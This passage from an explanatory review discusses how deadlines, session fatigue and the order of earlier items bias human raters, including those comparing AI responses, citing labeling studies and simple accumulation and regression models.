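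A head start towards "relevant" would produce roughly this pattern. In the accumulation model, a rater who starts at 0.3 and has a drift of 0.5 towards the right answer recognises 92% of relevant documents with thresholds of ±2 and 87% with ±0.5, while her false alarm rate rises from 17% to 71%. The participants changed much less, but also mainly in their false alarms. Their lean was towards one of the two answers, however, and the experiment did not link it to any feature of the documents. Such a lean would cancel out in a pairwise comparison, as general leniency does.

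The limits were also mild for many participants. On average, they used 9 seconds when allowed 15, and 17 seconds when allowed 60. They exceeded the 15-second limit in about 18% of judgements, mostly with full articles. An experiment like this shows that people can judge a news item's relevance quickly, but not what happens when the decisive flaw is in the last paragraph of a technical answer. In Maddalena's fourth experiment, raters' verdicts matched the existing labels less well on the two most technical subjects, ultraviolet damage to the eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning. The thesis suggests that time limits may suit general topics better.

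Average accuracy also doesn't show whether hurried raters make the same mistakes. In the dog experiment, Lim and colleagues repeatedly drew three people who had seen the photographs for 0.1 seconds and kept the pictures on which at least two named the same breed. The agreed breed was right 99.6% of the time, although only 161 of the 250 pictures were kept, against 212 with one second of viewing. Hurried raters therefore seldom agreed on a wrong breed, so a vote could remove most of their errors. A bias towards longer answers would push many raters towards the same wrong answer, and a vote would not remove those errors, even if average accuracy had barely fallen.

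### Weighing arguments and sources

Parrish and colleagues set time limits on a task more like comparing AI answers. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 words, which was too long to read in the time allowed. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story with quotations supporting each answer, or the story with both quotations and a short written argument for each answer. In a pilot with 55 judges, accuracy was virtually the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. The slight gain from longer limits was largest when judges had only the story.

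Judges who also saw arguments, and whose task was therefore more like rating AI responses, gained little from extra time. The team introduced the longer limits in later rounds, when judges had more practice, which should have made extra time look more helpful, if anything. But the limits may not have been tight enough to matter. In the main phase, the median judge who saw arguments finished in 57 of the 90 seconds allowed. Alternatively, even two minutes may have been too short for a story of that length, and judges may have rushed under every limit.

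Unlike the relevance experiments, the main phase measured argument length. For every ten extra words in the argument for an answer, judges chose that answer about 1.2 percentage points more often, relative to how often they chose it when they saw only the story. The arguments for correct answers were not significantly longer than those for incorrect ones, so length did not help judges identify the correct answer.

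Some of this gain may reflect content, because the writers chose how long to make their arguments and the longer ones may have made a better case. The team did not report whether the effect of length differed between the 60-second and 120-second limits, which is the comparison needed to learn whether time pressure matters.

The experiment in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* gives clearer evidence that time can help, although it had no superficial cue. Its 393 participants, recruited through Prolific, had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents about a town's contaminated water and write an essay on whether the town should accept a company's offer to deal with it. Participants then rated the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of each document. In a pilot without time limits, people took 20 minutes on average to read the documents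 and write the essay.

Among the roughly 100 people who had no access to a language model, those given 30 minutes rated relevance correctly 50.8% of the time, compared with 42.6% for those given 10 minutes. For trustworthiness, the figures were 44.3% and 35.3%. These differences are only a little over twice their standard errors, but the effect of time was also clear across all the groups (F(1, 381) = 19.62 for relevance and 12.40 for trustworthiness). Based on these F values, time explains about 5% of the variation in relevance scores that the other factors leave unexplained, and about 3% for trustworthiness. These effects are modest for a threefold difference in time.

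Several features of the design make it hard to apply the result to raters. The team counted "I didn't read this" as a wrong answer, so some of the gain may come from people opening more documents. Participants rated the documents from memory, seeing only their titles. The team randomised access to the language model, but the paper is less clear about how it decided who got 10 minutes and who got 30. The two groups also received different totals, $4 and $8, though at the same hourly rate.

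More time did not make the essays more balanced. The team scored one-sidedness as the difference between the number of valid arguments for the offer and the number against it. Among people writing without a language model, this difference rose from 2.5 with 10 minutes to 4.4 with 30. People with more time also wrote more arguments, 5.1 instead of 3.0, which accounts for most of the rise, so the essays were about equally one-sided in proportion. People used the extra time mainly to add arguments for the side they had already taken. A rater who forms an early preference for the longer answer might likewise use extra time to find reasons for it. The accumulation model leaves this out because it treats new evidence as independent of the rater's current preference.

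Psychological studies have found both harmful and helpful effects of time pressure. The same paper cites work by Gonthier in which people under time pressure reasoned worse and relied more on mental shortcuts. Lim and colleagues cite Chajut and Algom (2003), who found that shorter time limits improved selective attention in the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word while ignoring the word itself, which may spell a different colour. The word is an irrelevant cue that takes effect almost at once, so if the head-start account were complete, time pressure should increase the word's influence. Time pressure may also narrow attention to the task. Lim and colleagues mention another study in which mild time pressure improved students' reading comprehension and severe pressure reduced it.

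Ignoring a printed word is much easier than ignoring the length of an answer, since a rater may believe that a longer answer is more thorough. Still, the Stroop result is a reason not to assume that every deadline strengthens every cue. The labeling experiments support a narrower conclusion, that moderate time limits reduce accuracy only slightly on short, simple items and that time pressure reduces it more on longer tasks.

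### Response time as a sign of reliability

Platforms usually record how long each judgement took, and researchers have used these times to decide which labels to trust. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues studied crowdworkers who decided whether a web address matched a name in a news article. The workers set their own pace and earned one cent per decision.

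Workers who took longer were more often right on some items and more often wrong on others, and on some items time made no difference. Across the whole task, however, workers who were unusually fast or slow tended to give worse labels. The team built a statistical model that estimates a normal range of times for each item and each worker's tendency to make a genuine attempt. The model gives less weight to labels whose times fall outside that range. Its classifications were up to 11% more accurate than those of competing methods, some of which already estimated each worker's reliability from the labels alone.

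Such a model can detect people who click without reading or leave the task open while they do something else. It is less suited to detecting a bias that conscientious raters share. If most of them spend a normal amount of time on a pair and choose the longer answer, their timings give no reason to doubt the label.

Work on preference learning often treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. This is part of the reasoning behind ResponseRank, which compares response times within one rater and among texts of similar length. In the accumulation model, a choice can be quick because a large quality difference produces a steep drift, or because a head start shortens the path to one threshold. If the head start favors longer texts, a reward model trained with speed as a measure of preference strength could learn an exaggerated preference for length.

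The same fact lets researchers look for head starts in existing time-stamped comparisons, without imposing a deadline on anyone. For pairs of equal quality, with thresholds of ±2 and a head start of 0.3 for the longer answer, the model predicts that raters take 3.6 units of time on average to choose the longer answer and 4.4 to choose the shorter one. If length acts only through a constant drift, the two averages are equal. Researchers would have to compare choices within each rater, because raters who care a great deal about length would choose the longer answer both often and quickly, which could create the same gap in the pooled data.

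## Fatigue in long labeling sessions

Session fatigue is a loss of effort or attention caused by the labeling a rater has already done in one sitting. Raters usually get faster as a session goes on, but this may be because they are tired, bored or better at the job. Several studies have found that labels drift a little over a session or a longer project, though fatigue is only one possible cause. None of them shows that length, layout or tone sways tired raters more than fresh ones.

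### What else changes during a session

- Boredom. A bored rater could still do the work well but no longer wants to. A change of task should help her at once, whereas a tired rater needs rest.
- Learning. She gets quicker because she knows what to look for, and her labels improve.
- Settling into a scale. The first few answers give her little idea of what deserves a 4 out of 5 in this batch. Her scores may rise or fall as she finds out, without any loss of effort.
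- Time of day. A rater who starts at nine finishes her third hour at noon, and lunchtime may affect her more than the three hours of work.
- Distress. An answer about abuse or suicide can upset a rater early in a session, long before she is tired.

A break helps distinguish fatigue from learning, because it should restore a tired rater's attention without making her forget what she has learned. Boredom is harder to isolate. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) report that more than half the raters on Microsoft's labeling platform worked on more than one kind of task within any twelve-minute window, probably because they were bored. Raters who switched more were slightly less accurate, but the team does not claim that switching was the cause.

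### Why a tired rater might rely on a cue

The usual explanation is satisficing, choosing a good-enough answer instead of weighing all the options. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) cites survey research in which people satisficed more as questionnaires got longer, and suggests that raters may do the same.

Suppose a rater has spent two hours checking pairs of answers, like the two about the sticking door, for missing steps. She may now settle for any reason she could defend, such as "this one is more detailed," which she can judge at a glance. Her quality weight falls, and her cue weight may rise.

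But satisficing doesn't have to favour the longer answer. A rater who wants to finish could pick the response she reads first, which is a position bias, or click at random, which adds noise. She could also choose a tie if the task allows it.

Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), describes an experiment in which raters checked labels they believed an AI system had produced. They were less likely to correct a label if flagging the error also required them to supply the right value. Avoiding effort can therefore lead people to accept what they are shown, although the experiment varied the work needed to correct a label, not the length of the session.

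The closest evidence that fatigue strengthens a superficial cue comes from elections. *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016) examines how votes on the same contest differed in places where more local issues pushed it further down the ballot. Voters who faced more decisions before a contest were more likely to abstain, vote for the status quo or pick the first-listed candidate. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this fatigue, abstentions would have been 8% lower and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

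Here the moderator is the number of earlier decisions and the cue is the order of the names. Tired voters may have thought less about the candidates while the cue weight stayed the same. In the two-weight model, a lower quality weight is enough to raise the first option's share. Suppose the cue is first place instead of padding, and the first option is better in half the contests and worse in the other half. A person with a quality weight of 2 and a cue weight of 1 picks the first option 61% of the time. If the quality weight falls to 1 and the cue weight doesn't change, that share rises to 69%.

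Satisficing may also explain only part of the first-place advantage. Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, reports that Meredith and Salant found that being listed first raised a candidate's chance of winning office by almost five percentage points. They concluded that voters who take the first acceptable name do not fully account for this advantage.

The popular idea that tired people fall back on the easy option owes much to a study of Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by its end, and about 65% again after a meal break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the case order was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break.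 Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) then used simulations to show that judges could produce some of the drop by avoiding starting long cases just before a break, since favourable rulings take longer. The size of the drop also calls for caution, because the labeling studies below found changes of only a few points.

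### Scores over a session at Bing

Thomas and colleagues studied several hundred thousand labels from Bing's routine work. Raters scored web pages for a given search as bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect, which the team converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The raters had read tens of pages of guidelines, passed a qualifying test and faced ongoing audits. They were paid by the hour rather than per label. The team counted labels as one session if no break between them lasted more than an hour.

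Scores rose by 1.09 points for each hour of a session. One step on the scale is 25 points, so this is equivalent to raising about one label in 23 by a single step. The gap between consecutive scores also tended to shrink by 0.016 points per label, and each label took 0.16 seconds less than the last. The speedup must level off eventually, because at that rate a rater would be 16 seconds faster by her hundredth label.

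Thomas and colleagues think the most likely cause is mental fatigue. Raters had to judge a page's expertise and suitability for the region as well as its topic, and a tired rater may find it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check. They also consider whether the buttons for good scores were easier to click. They doubt that raters had merely become fluent, because scores converged as labeling got faster. But raters who are getting used to a scale might also give fewer extreme scores. The session analysis did not compare the labels with correct ones, so it can't show whether the later scores were worse.

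The hour of the day had a larger effect. Average scores ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 points above it, and were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. in the rater's local time. The statistical model allowed for differences between raters, so the pattern is not due only to different people working at night. Thomas and colleagues suggest that mood may explain it, since other research has found that mood follows a similar daily pattern.

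The session effect also depended on the time of day, with scores rising most steeply over sessions at about 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. but falling over sessions in the middle of the night. Rising scores are therefore not a reliable sign of fatigue, since long night sessions should have raised scores too if tiredness simply made raters more generous. Tired raters may settle for "bad" at night and "good" by day, or something other than tiredness may explain the pattern.

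These shifts are small compared with the differences between raters. Even after adjustment for the session effect, the typical scores of the middle half of raters spanned 13 points. But versions of a search engine usually differ by only a few points, so a company that had one version scored at night and the other at noon could easily pick the wrong one. Thomas and colleagues advise releasing the work for all versions at the same time, and suggest that capping the number of labels per session or day may help.

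### Drift within smaller batches

Beck and colleagues looked for a similar drift in the labels given to the tweets that Kern and colleagues had used to compare screen layouts. Each of 908 crowdworkers labeled a batch of 50 tweets. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive".

When Beck and colleagues analysed the five layouts separately, they found a significant decline in flagging in five of the ten combinations of layout and label. The pattern was not what they would expect if earlier tweets had changed how raters saw later ones. They tentatively suggest fatigue or boredom, since every rater had the same number of tweets to label. Not flagging a tweet may also be the easier choice for someone who has stopped reading closely.

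They warn, however, that all the raters of a batch saw its tweets in the same order. The last position therefore always held the same 60 tweets, one from each batch, and these may have been slightly milder than the 60 in the first position.

The result is also less certain than it looks. The published standard errors are about as large as they would be if all 44,550 labels were independent. They are not independent, because up to 15 people labeled each tweet, and people tend to agree about an obviously hateful one. If the correlation between two raters' labels for the same tweet was 0.3, for example, the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. The decline in "offensive" labels would then still be statistically significant, but the decline in "hate speech" labels would not.

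*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows how a change between days can be mistaken for gradual drift. Two raters judged whether contrasting phrases in research papers, such as "rather than", were annoying. One rater's share of "annoying" labels rose over the project, but almost all of the rise occurred between two batches that the rater labeled on different days. For one group of papers, the share jumped from 5.6% to 10.0%. The rate was flat within each batch.

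Raters who choose to work for a long time may also differ from those who stop early. In *WarBias*, Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) asked volunteers to check AI-written Ukrainian sentences about veterans and displaced people, swiping right to accept a card and left to reject it. All six volunteers with long sessions rejected a smaller share of cards after the first twenty. This compares each volunteer's later cards with their own earlier ones, so the drop doesn't just reflect lenient people staying longer. With no real trend, all six would change in the same direction about 3% of the time.

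The volunteers may have become careless, or they may have learned which sentences were acceptable. About one card in ten contained a planted error, such as a sentence that failed to counter the stereotype it was meant to answer. These errors could help distinguish the two explanations, because a careless rater would miss more of them late in the session, while a rater who had learned the task would still catch them. But a session of 50 cards has only about five planted errors, too few to show a trend for one person. The app also explained each missed error immediately, which would help raters catch later ones.

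### Sentiment labels over ten weeks

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The main work ran from March to May in seven successive batches, so the study covers a long project rather than fatigue in a single sitting.

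Agreement among the students, on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and two of the three students showed a consistent increase. The team calls this autopilot, meaning that the students repeated a label without much thought.

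Runs of the same label can also get longer when a rater still reads carefully but uses one label more often. If she judges every tweet separately, the average run length is 1 / (1 − S), where S is the chance that two tweets picked at random get the same label. The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6 tweets. If 60% of a student's labels were neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average run would be 1.85. Calling more borderline tweets neutral would therefore lengthen a student's runs.

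Speed did not predict disagreement on individual tweets. The time between labels was almost identical for tweets on which all three students agreed and tweets on which they did not. Labeling sped up most between the first and second batches, while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after speed had leveled off. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute both changes to lower engagement in the later batches, not to speed itself.

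The time between the students' labels for a tweet predicted agreement much better. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within the same minute, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. In the last batch, the time between the first and last label for a tweet averaged over 20 days. The team links this to university tests and deadlines, which made the students spread their work over more days. Students who labeled a tweet within the same minute may also have been sitting together and talking about it, even though the software hid their labels from one another. If so, early agreement may have been unusually high, and some of the later decline would come from working apart.

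### A proposal about raters' states

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that working conditions can bias the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. They focus mainly on distress, but unlike the studies above, they name a type of response that this bias would favor. Their argument has five steps.

1. A rater's state affects her choices. She might prefer response A when calm and response B when distressed. The authors cite psychological research in which people use their feelings as information when they judge quality.
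2. Some raters work in conditions that change their state. There is good evidence of strain among content moderators, who review violent and abusive material in large volumes. The authors concede that there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses. Those people might carry distress over from moderation work, or encounter prompts about self-harm in the comparisons themselves.
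3. The change favours a particular kind of response. The authors suggest that raters under sustained strain prefer responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally and delay any advice. They base this on attachment theory and have no data from raters.
4. Averaging does not remove a shift that raters share. If 20% of labels come from distressed raters, and distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response, that response gains 3 points overall.
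5. Training passes the shift on. If a response's chance of winning a comparison rises from 50% to 53%, its lead in the reward model's scores grows by about 0.12. Training the chatbot to score highly can then enlarge the effect, depending on how strongly developers penalise departures from its earlier behaviour.

The last two steps follow mathematically if a consistent shift exists and the reward model learns it accurately. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, which has the least evidence. The 20% and 15 points are illustrative, not measured. The third step is also a claim that the cue weight for validating language rises, although immediate comfort may be a real merit in a reply to someone who is grieving.

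Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a framework for auditing it, but do not demonstrate an effect. A direct test would measure whether raters prefer validating responses more as their exposure to distressing material grows, but only their employers have the data to do this. The planned pilot study would look for the predicted style in the outputs of publicly available models. Finding that style could not show that raters' distress caused it, because those models differ in many other ways.

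Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, also assumed an effect of fatigue, simulating raters whose performance fell by 2% or 4% when they were tired. Choosing raters partly by their mood and fatigue reduced labeling errors in the simulation, but this result can't show whether real raters lose that much accuracy when tired, or whether their errors favour padded answers.

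### Measuring the effect on cue weights

The studies of real raters measure how high the labels are, how much they vary or how often raters agree, but none measures a cue weight. A general rise in scores cancels out when a rater compares two responses, and a narrower spread can occur with a stronger bias, a weaker one or no change in bias. The table gives made-up scores out of 100 for one fresh rater and three tired ones.

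| Rater | Worse, plain | Worse, padded | Better, plain | Better, padded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 65 |
| Tired, quality counts half as much | 60 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Tired, quality and padding both count half as much | 62.5 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 70 |
| Tired, padding no longer counts | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

All three tired raters give higher scores on average, with less variation, as the Bing raters did. But the first can no longer tell a better plain answer from a worse padded one, while the last is no longer swayed by padding. A researcher cannot identify from averages and spreads alone which kind of tired rater produced the labels.

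A steady pace is also weak evidence against fatigue, because a rater can keep reading at the same speed while paying less attention. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* timed raters across 60 comparisons of short stories, partly to check for fatigue, and found that the fastest rater kept a consistent pace throughout.

The study of annoying phrases comes closer to the right test. Its items came in random order, so the drift should have shifted the labels for every group of phrases alike, and comparisons between groups should be more reliable than the overall rates. The study also tested whether one of its main contrasts changed between the two batches, and found no sign that it had for either rater (p = 0.82 and 0.54). A company could run the same check on its records of AI comparisons if the pairs came in random order. Longer answers would then be as likely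 to be better late in a session as early on, so if they began to win more often, the raters' behaviour must have changed. The records alone would not show whether the raters had started to reward padding or had become better at recognising useful detail.

A direct experiment would use test pairs that vary quality and padding separately. Everyone would practise on an earlier day, so that most of the learning was over. On the test day, the researchers would randomly assign raters to one of four groups:

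- The first does no labeling before the test pairs.
- The second labels ordinary pairs for two hours and goes straight on to the test pairs.
- The third does the same two hours of work, then rests for half an hour.
- The fourth does the same two hours, then spends half an hour on a different kind of labeling.

The four groups should start at staggered times so that they all reach the test pairs at the same hour. The ordinary pairs should contain nothing distressing, and the longer answer should be better in half of them, so that raters do not learn to trust or distrust length. Each rater should see the test pairs in a different random order. The researchers would also have to persuade nearly everyone to finish, perhaps by paying only for a complete session, because the most tired raters are the most likely to leave.

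If the second group chose more padded answers than the first but the third did not, learning would be an unlikely explanation, because half an hour's rest would not undo learning. If the fourth group also recovered, boredom would be more likely than tiredness. Showing a few pairs twice would help measure how inconsistent raters are. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which raters gave a near-identical copy of a document a different label 15–24% of the time, so the researchers would look for a rise above each rater's usual inconsistency.

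The experiment would need to be large. If fatigue changes choices between padded and plain answers by only a few percentage points, like the drifts in the tweet study, the margin of error has to be smaller than that. For pairs of equal quality in which fresh raters choose the padded answer 73% of the time, a margin of 3 points on the difference between two groups requires about 1,700 independent choices per group, or at least 85 raters per group judging 20 such pairs each.

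## The influence of earlier items

Earlier items can affect a rater's next label even when she is not tired. After she reads an excellent answer, a decent one may look poor by comparison, or she may keep giving high scores. Researchers have found both kinds of sequence effect. Most of the evidence comes from people who labeled one item at a time, so it applies only partly to choosing between two AI responses.

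### Five kinds of influence

| Influence | Labeling example | Correlation between successive labels |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | After an excellent answer, she gives a decent one 3 out of 5 instead of 4. | Negative |
| Assimilation | After an excellent answer, she notices what a decent one has in common with it and gives it 5. | Positive |
| Anchoring | Having just given a 2, she starts from 2 and moves up only to 3 for an answer worth 4. | Positive |
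| Gambler's fallacy | After marking four claims false, she feels that a true one is due and marks the fifth true. | Negative |
| Mere exposure | She scores the tenth page from a website higher than the first because the name has become familiar. | None, unless the same source comes up twice in a row |

A sequence effect can be either contrast or assimilation, and anchoring is one cause of assimilation. The gambler's fallacy moves labels in the same direction as contrast, but it works through the rater's expectations rather than her perception of the item. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, cite evidence of the fallacy among loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires.

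The sign of the correlation therefore does not identify the cause. A correlation near zero also does not prove that earlier items had no influence, because contrast and anchoring could cancel each other out.

### Successive labels in four tasks

Mathur and colleagues looked for these correlations in existing crowdsourced data by fitting this equation:

```
present label = β0 + β1·(previous label) + β2·(expert label) + noise
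```

The equation includes the expert label because two true claims may appear in a row by chance, and then even a perfect rater gives the same label twice. If a rating depends only on the current item, β1 is zero. For yes-or-no labels, the team used the logistic version of the equation and also controlled for how often each rater said "true" overall.

In the textual entailment task, raters decided whether one sentence followed from another. In the event ordering task, they decided which of two events happened first. Among raters who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β1 was −0.169 for entailment and −0.567 for event ordering. The effect on event ordering is large. A rater who would pick a label half the time after giving the opposite label would pick it 36% of the time after giving the same label. For entailment, the figure is 46%.

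The result for event ordering is less clear when all raters are included. The paper's table gives a β1 of 0.198, but its text describes the correlation as negative. A positive value would make sense because some raters gave every item the same label, so their labels always matched the previous one. Without those raters, β1 was −0.511.

A third task, scoring the emotions in news headlines, showed no significant correlation among the better raters. They scored six other qualities between one score for anger and the next, which may explain the lack of correlation.

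In the fourth task, raters used a 100-point slider to score how well a machine translation kept the meaning of a human one. The correlation between consecutive scores was positive here, at 0.030 for good raters and 0.192 for those whose work the original project had rejected. When a good rater's previous score was one standard deviation higher, her present score was on average 0.03 standard deviations higher.

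The previous score acts much like a superficial cue in this task, since it is irrelevant to the current translation. The weight on the reference score, a proxy for quality, was 0.741 for good raters and 0.256 for rejected ones. Rejected raters therefore responded less to quality and more to the irrelevant cue, a pattern that noise alone would not produce. But a rater whose strictness repeatedly rises and falls would also give neighbouring sentences similar scores, even if the sentences did not influence one another. The team controlled for a sentence's position in the batch, which accounts for a steady rise or fall in strictness but not for repeated fluctuations.

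Over a batch of 100 sentences, the influence of the previous score (β1) fell from 0.044 in the first third to 0.032 and then 0.015 for good raters, and from 0.063 to 0.014 for a middling group. It should have grown if fatigue made raters rely more on their last score. Rejected raters showed no decline, and their β1 was highest in the last third, at 0.225. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the decline in the other groups came from raters learning to use the scale. Early scores on any relative scale are partly guesses. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation (2022)* describes an experiment where this is explicit: people see circles one at a time and place each in a tenth of the set before they have seen the rest. Because 100 sentences is a short batch, these results don't show what happens after several hours.

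In single raters' scores, sentences that came after a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that came after a poorly rated one. Averaging the scores of 15 raters reduced the gap to 0.12 but could not remove it, because everyone who scored a batch saw the sentences in the same order.

These gaps are larger than the correlation implies. If scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds lie about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a β1 of 0.030 implies a gap of only 0.07. The regression may understate the effect because its reference scores came from raters who saw the same order and shared the same bias. Each batch also had only one order, so some good sentences may have followed other good ones by chance, which would inflate the gaps.

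### One document or twenty

Two experiments on search results seem to show effects in opposite directions. *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (Scholer, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) found a contrast effect. According to Thomas and colleagues' summary of the design, raters began with 20 documents of high, medium or low quality and then judged 28 more. Raters who started with good documents rated the later ones about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than raters who started with bad ones.

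Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, found mostly assimilation. They hired 220 professional raters to label web pages for 400 Bing searches as bad, good or perfect. One group judged the target page alone, and two others judged it right after another page for the same search. Raters who had just labeled a page good or perfect gave the target that same label more often than any other. After a bad page, however, they were less likely to label the target "bad" than raters who had seen it alone.

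The evidence is much stronger for pages that followed a good page (χ² = 80.49) than for those that followed a bad (8.91) or perfect one (6.76). With the two degrees of freedom the paper states, the two weaker results have p-values of about 0.01 and 0.03, several times larger than those it reports. Some of the matching labels may also come from generous raters, who would tend to call both pages perfect anyway.

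Shokouhi and colleagues do not think their result refutes the earlier one. A single document may lead a rater to expect that the next will be similar, but it is unlikely to change what she expects of a whole topic, whereas twenty documents can change her general standard. Thomas and colleagues add an explanation based on work by Epley and Gilovich, who proposed that people start from their own earlier judgement and adjust it for the differences they notice. A rater's labels therefore stay closer together when the differences are small or hard to see than when they are obvious.

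Both effects can occur in the same rater. Suppose she scores an item like this:

```
score = quality + 0.1·(last item - usual level) - 0.4·(standard - usual level)
```

The rater's standard starts at its usual level and moves 5% of the way towards each item she sees. After one document that is a point better than usual, her standard has risen by 0.05. Assimilation then adds 0.1 to the next score and contrast subtracts 0.02, for a net change of +0.08. After 20 such documents, her standard has risen by 0.64, so contrast subtracts 0.26 and the net change is −0.16. These weights are invented, but an experiment could test the idea by varying the length of the opening run to find where assimilation turns into contrast.

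### First labels and familiar websites at Bing

Thomas and colleagues also looked for anchoring in more than 300,000 of Bing's routine labels, from almost 600 raters. They compared the first label in each session with all the later ones. When a session began with "bad", later labels were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". When it began with "perfect", later "perfect" labels were 47% more common. Only "fair", which raters seldom used, did not follow the pattern.

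These percentages could partly reflect who the raters were. Their typical scores ranged from 7 to 79 out of 100, and a rater who often uses "perfect" is likely both to begin with it and to use it again. A second analysis deals with this better, because a fixed habit would make matches equally common throughout a session. Instead, the second label was the most likely to match the first, the third was less likely, and the chance of a match levelled off some time after the tenth.

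The decline is also slower than it would be if each label affected only the next one. In that case, with a correlation like the 0.030 in the translation data, the first label's influence would be negligible by the third. The first item seems to affect more than the label right after it, perhaps because it gives the rater a provisional scale that she revises as she sees more pages. The effect appeared even though sessions mixed many different searches.

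The same data showed an effect of familiarity. Raters scored a page about 0.5 points higher on the 100-point scale for each earlier page they had seen from the same website, so a site's fifth page got about 2 points more than its first. The general rise in scores during a session is unlikely to explain this, because the number of earlier encounters had almost no correlation with time in the session (r = 0.02). But sites that come up often may also be better, and the paper does not report whether scores were compared only within each site.

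An AI model's house style could become familiar in a similar way. A rater who has read fifty answers that open with a one-line summary and continue under bold headings might come to like that layout or find it tiresome. The Bing result concerns website names, so it gives no estimate for writing styles.

### Expectations from the batch and the questions

The mix of items in a batch may matter as well as their order. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016) gave 120 crowdworkers 30 documents each on one topic. Three of the 30 documents were relevant in half of the batches, and 15 were relevant in the other half. The relevant documents were at the start, at the end or mixed in with the rest.

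When only three documents were relevant, precision (the share of documents labeled relevant that actually were) was highest if those three came first and lowest if they came last. Raters who saw the 27 irrelevant documents first labeled many of them relevant. They may have lowered their standard, or they may have felt that a relevant document was overdue. Raters who saw the relevant documents first also learned immediately what a relevant document looked like, and this learning is not a bias.

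Order made no significant difference when half the documents were relevant. The evidence for an effect in the other batches is weak because it comes from a single topic, with no checks for careless raters. The p-value of 0.007 was just below the study's threshold of 0.008, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

Raters sometimes notice that earlier items affect their scores. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had people score 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). In an interview, one rater said that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and given the next texts lower scores. This describes a contrast effect, but it is one person's recollection, and the team did not measure the effect.

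An earlier question about the same item can also influence a rater. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check AI responses for a list of errors and then score their overall quality. Another group scored quality without seeing the list. For almost every kind of error, the error labels were more strongly associated with the quality scores in the group that had used the list. They call this a priming effect, in which the checklist directed raters' attention to those errors.

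Priming is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it. The group with the checklist supplied both the error labels and the quality scores, while the other group's scores came from people who had not supplied the labels. Two judgements by one person usually agree more than judgements by two people, because someone who dislikes a response may both give it a low score and find errors in it. A fairer test would compare both groups' quality scores with error labels from a third group.

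Earlier items can help raters judge later ones correctly. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations (2019)* reports that raters agreed slightly more about the emotion in spoken remarks when they heard them in random order than when they heard them as a conversation. The conversational order may still give more accurate labels, since the same words can be a joke or a complaint depending on what came before. Similarly, raters judging a chatbot's reply in the middle of a long exchange need the earlier turns of that exchange, but not the unrelated exchange they judged just before.

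### What carries over to pairwise comparison

A higher or lower standard affects both responses in a pair, so it cancels out, as leniency does. A change in what a rater considers a normal length can also cancel out. If a series of long answers leads her to regard an extra 100 words as normal, both responses seem 100 words shorter to her, and the difference between them does not change.

The reset no longer cancels out if the rater judges the difference between two answers against the differences she has recently seen. Suppose one of the two answers about the sticking door is 60 words longer. She may hardly notice after several pairs that differed by 500 words, but the longer answer stands out after pairs that differed by ten. Her cue weight for length then depends on the previous pairs, so earlier items moderate the presentation effect.

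Earlier items can even reverse a length bias if the rater has an ideal length in mind. Such an ideal is realistic, since Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem. Suppose two equally good answers are 100 and 200 words long, and an answer loses one point of value in the two-weight model for every 100 words it is from the ideal.

| Rater's ideal length | How often she picks the longer answer |
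|---|---|
| 100 words | 27% |
| 150 words | 50% |
| 200 words | 73% |

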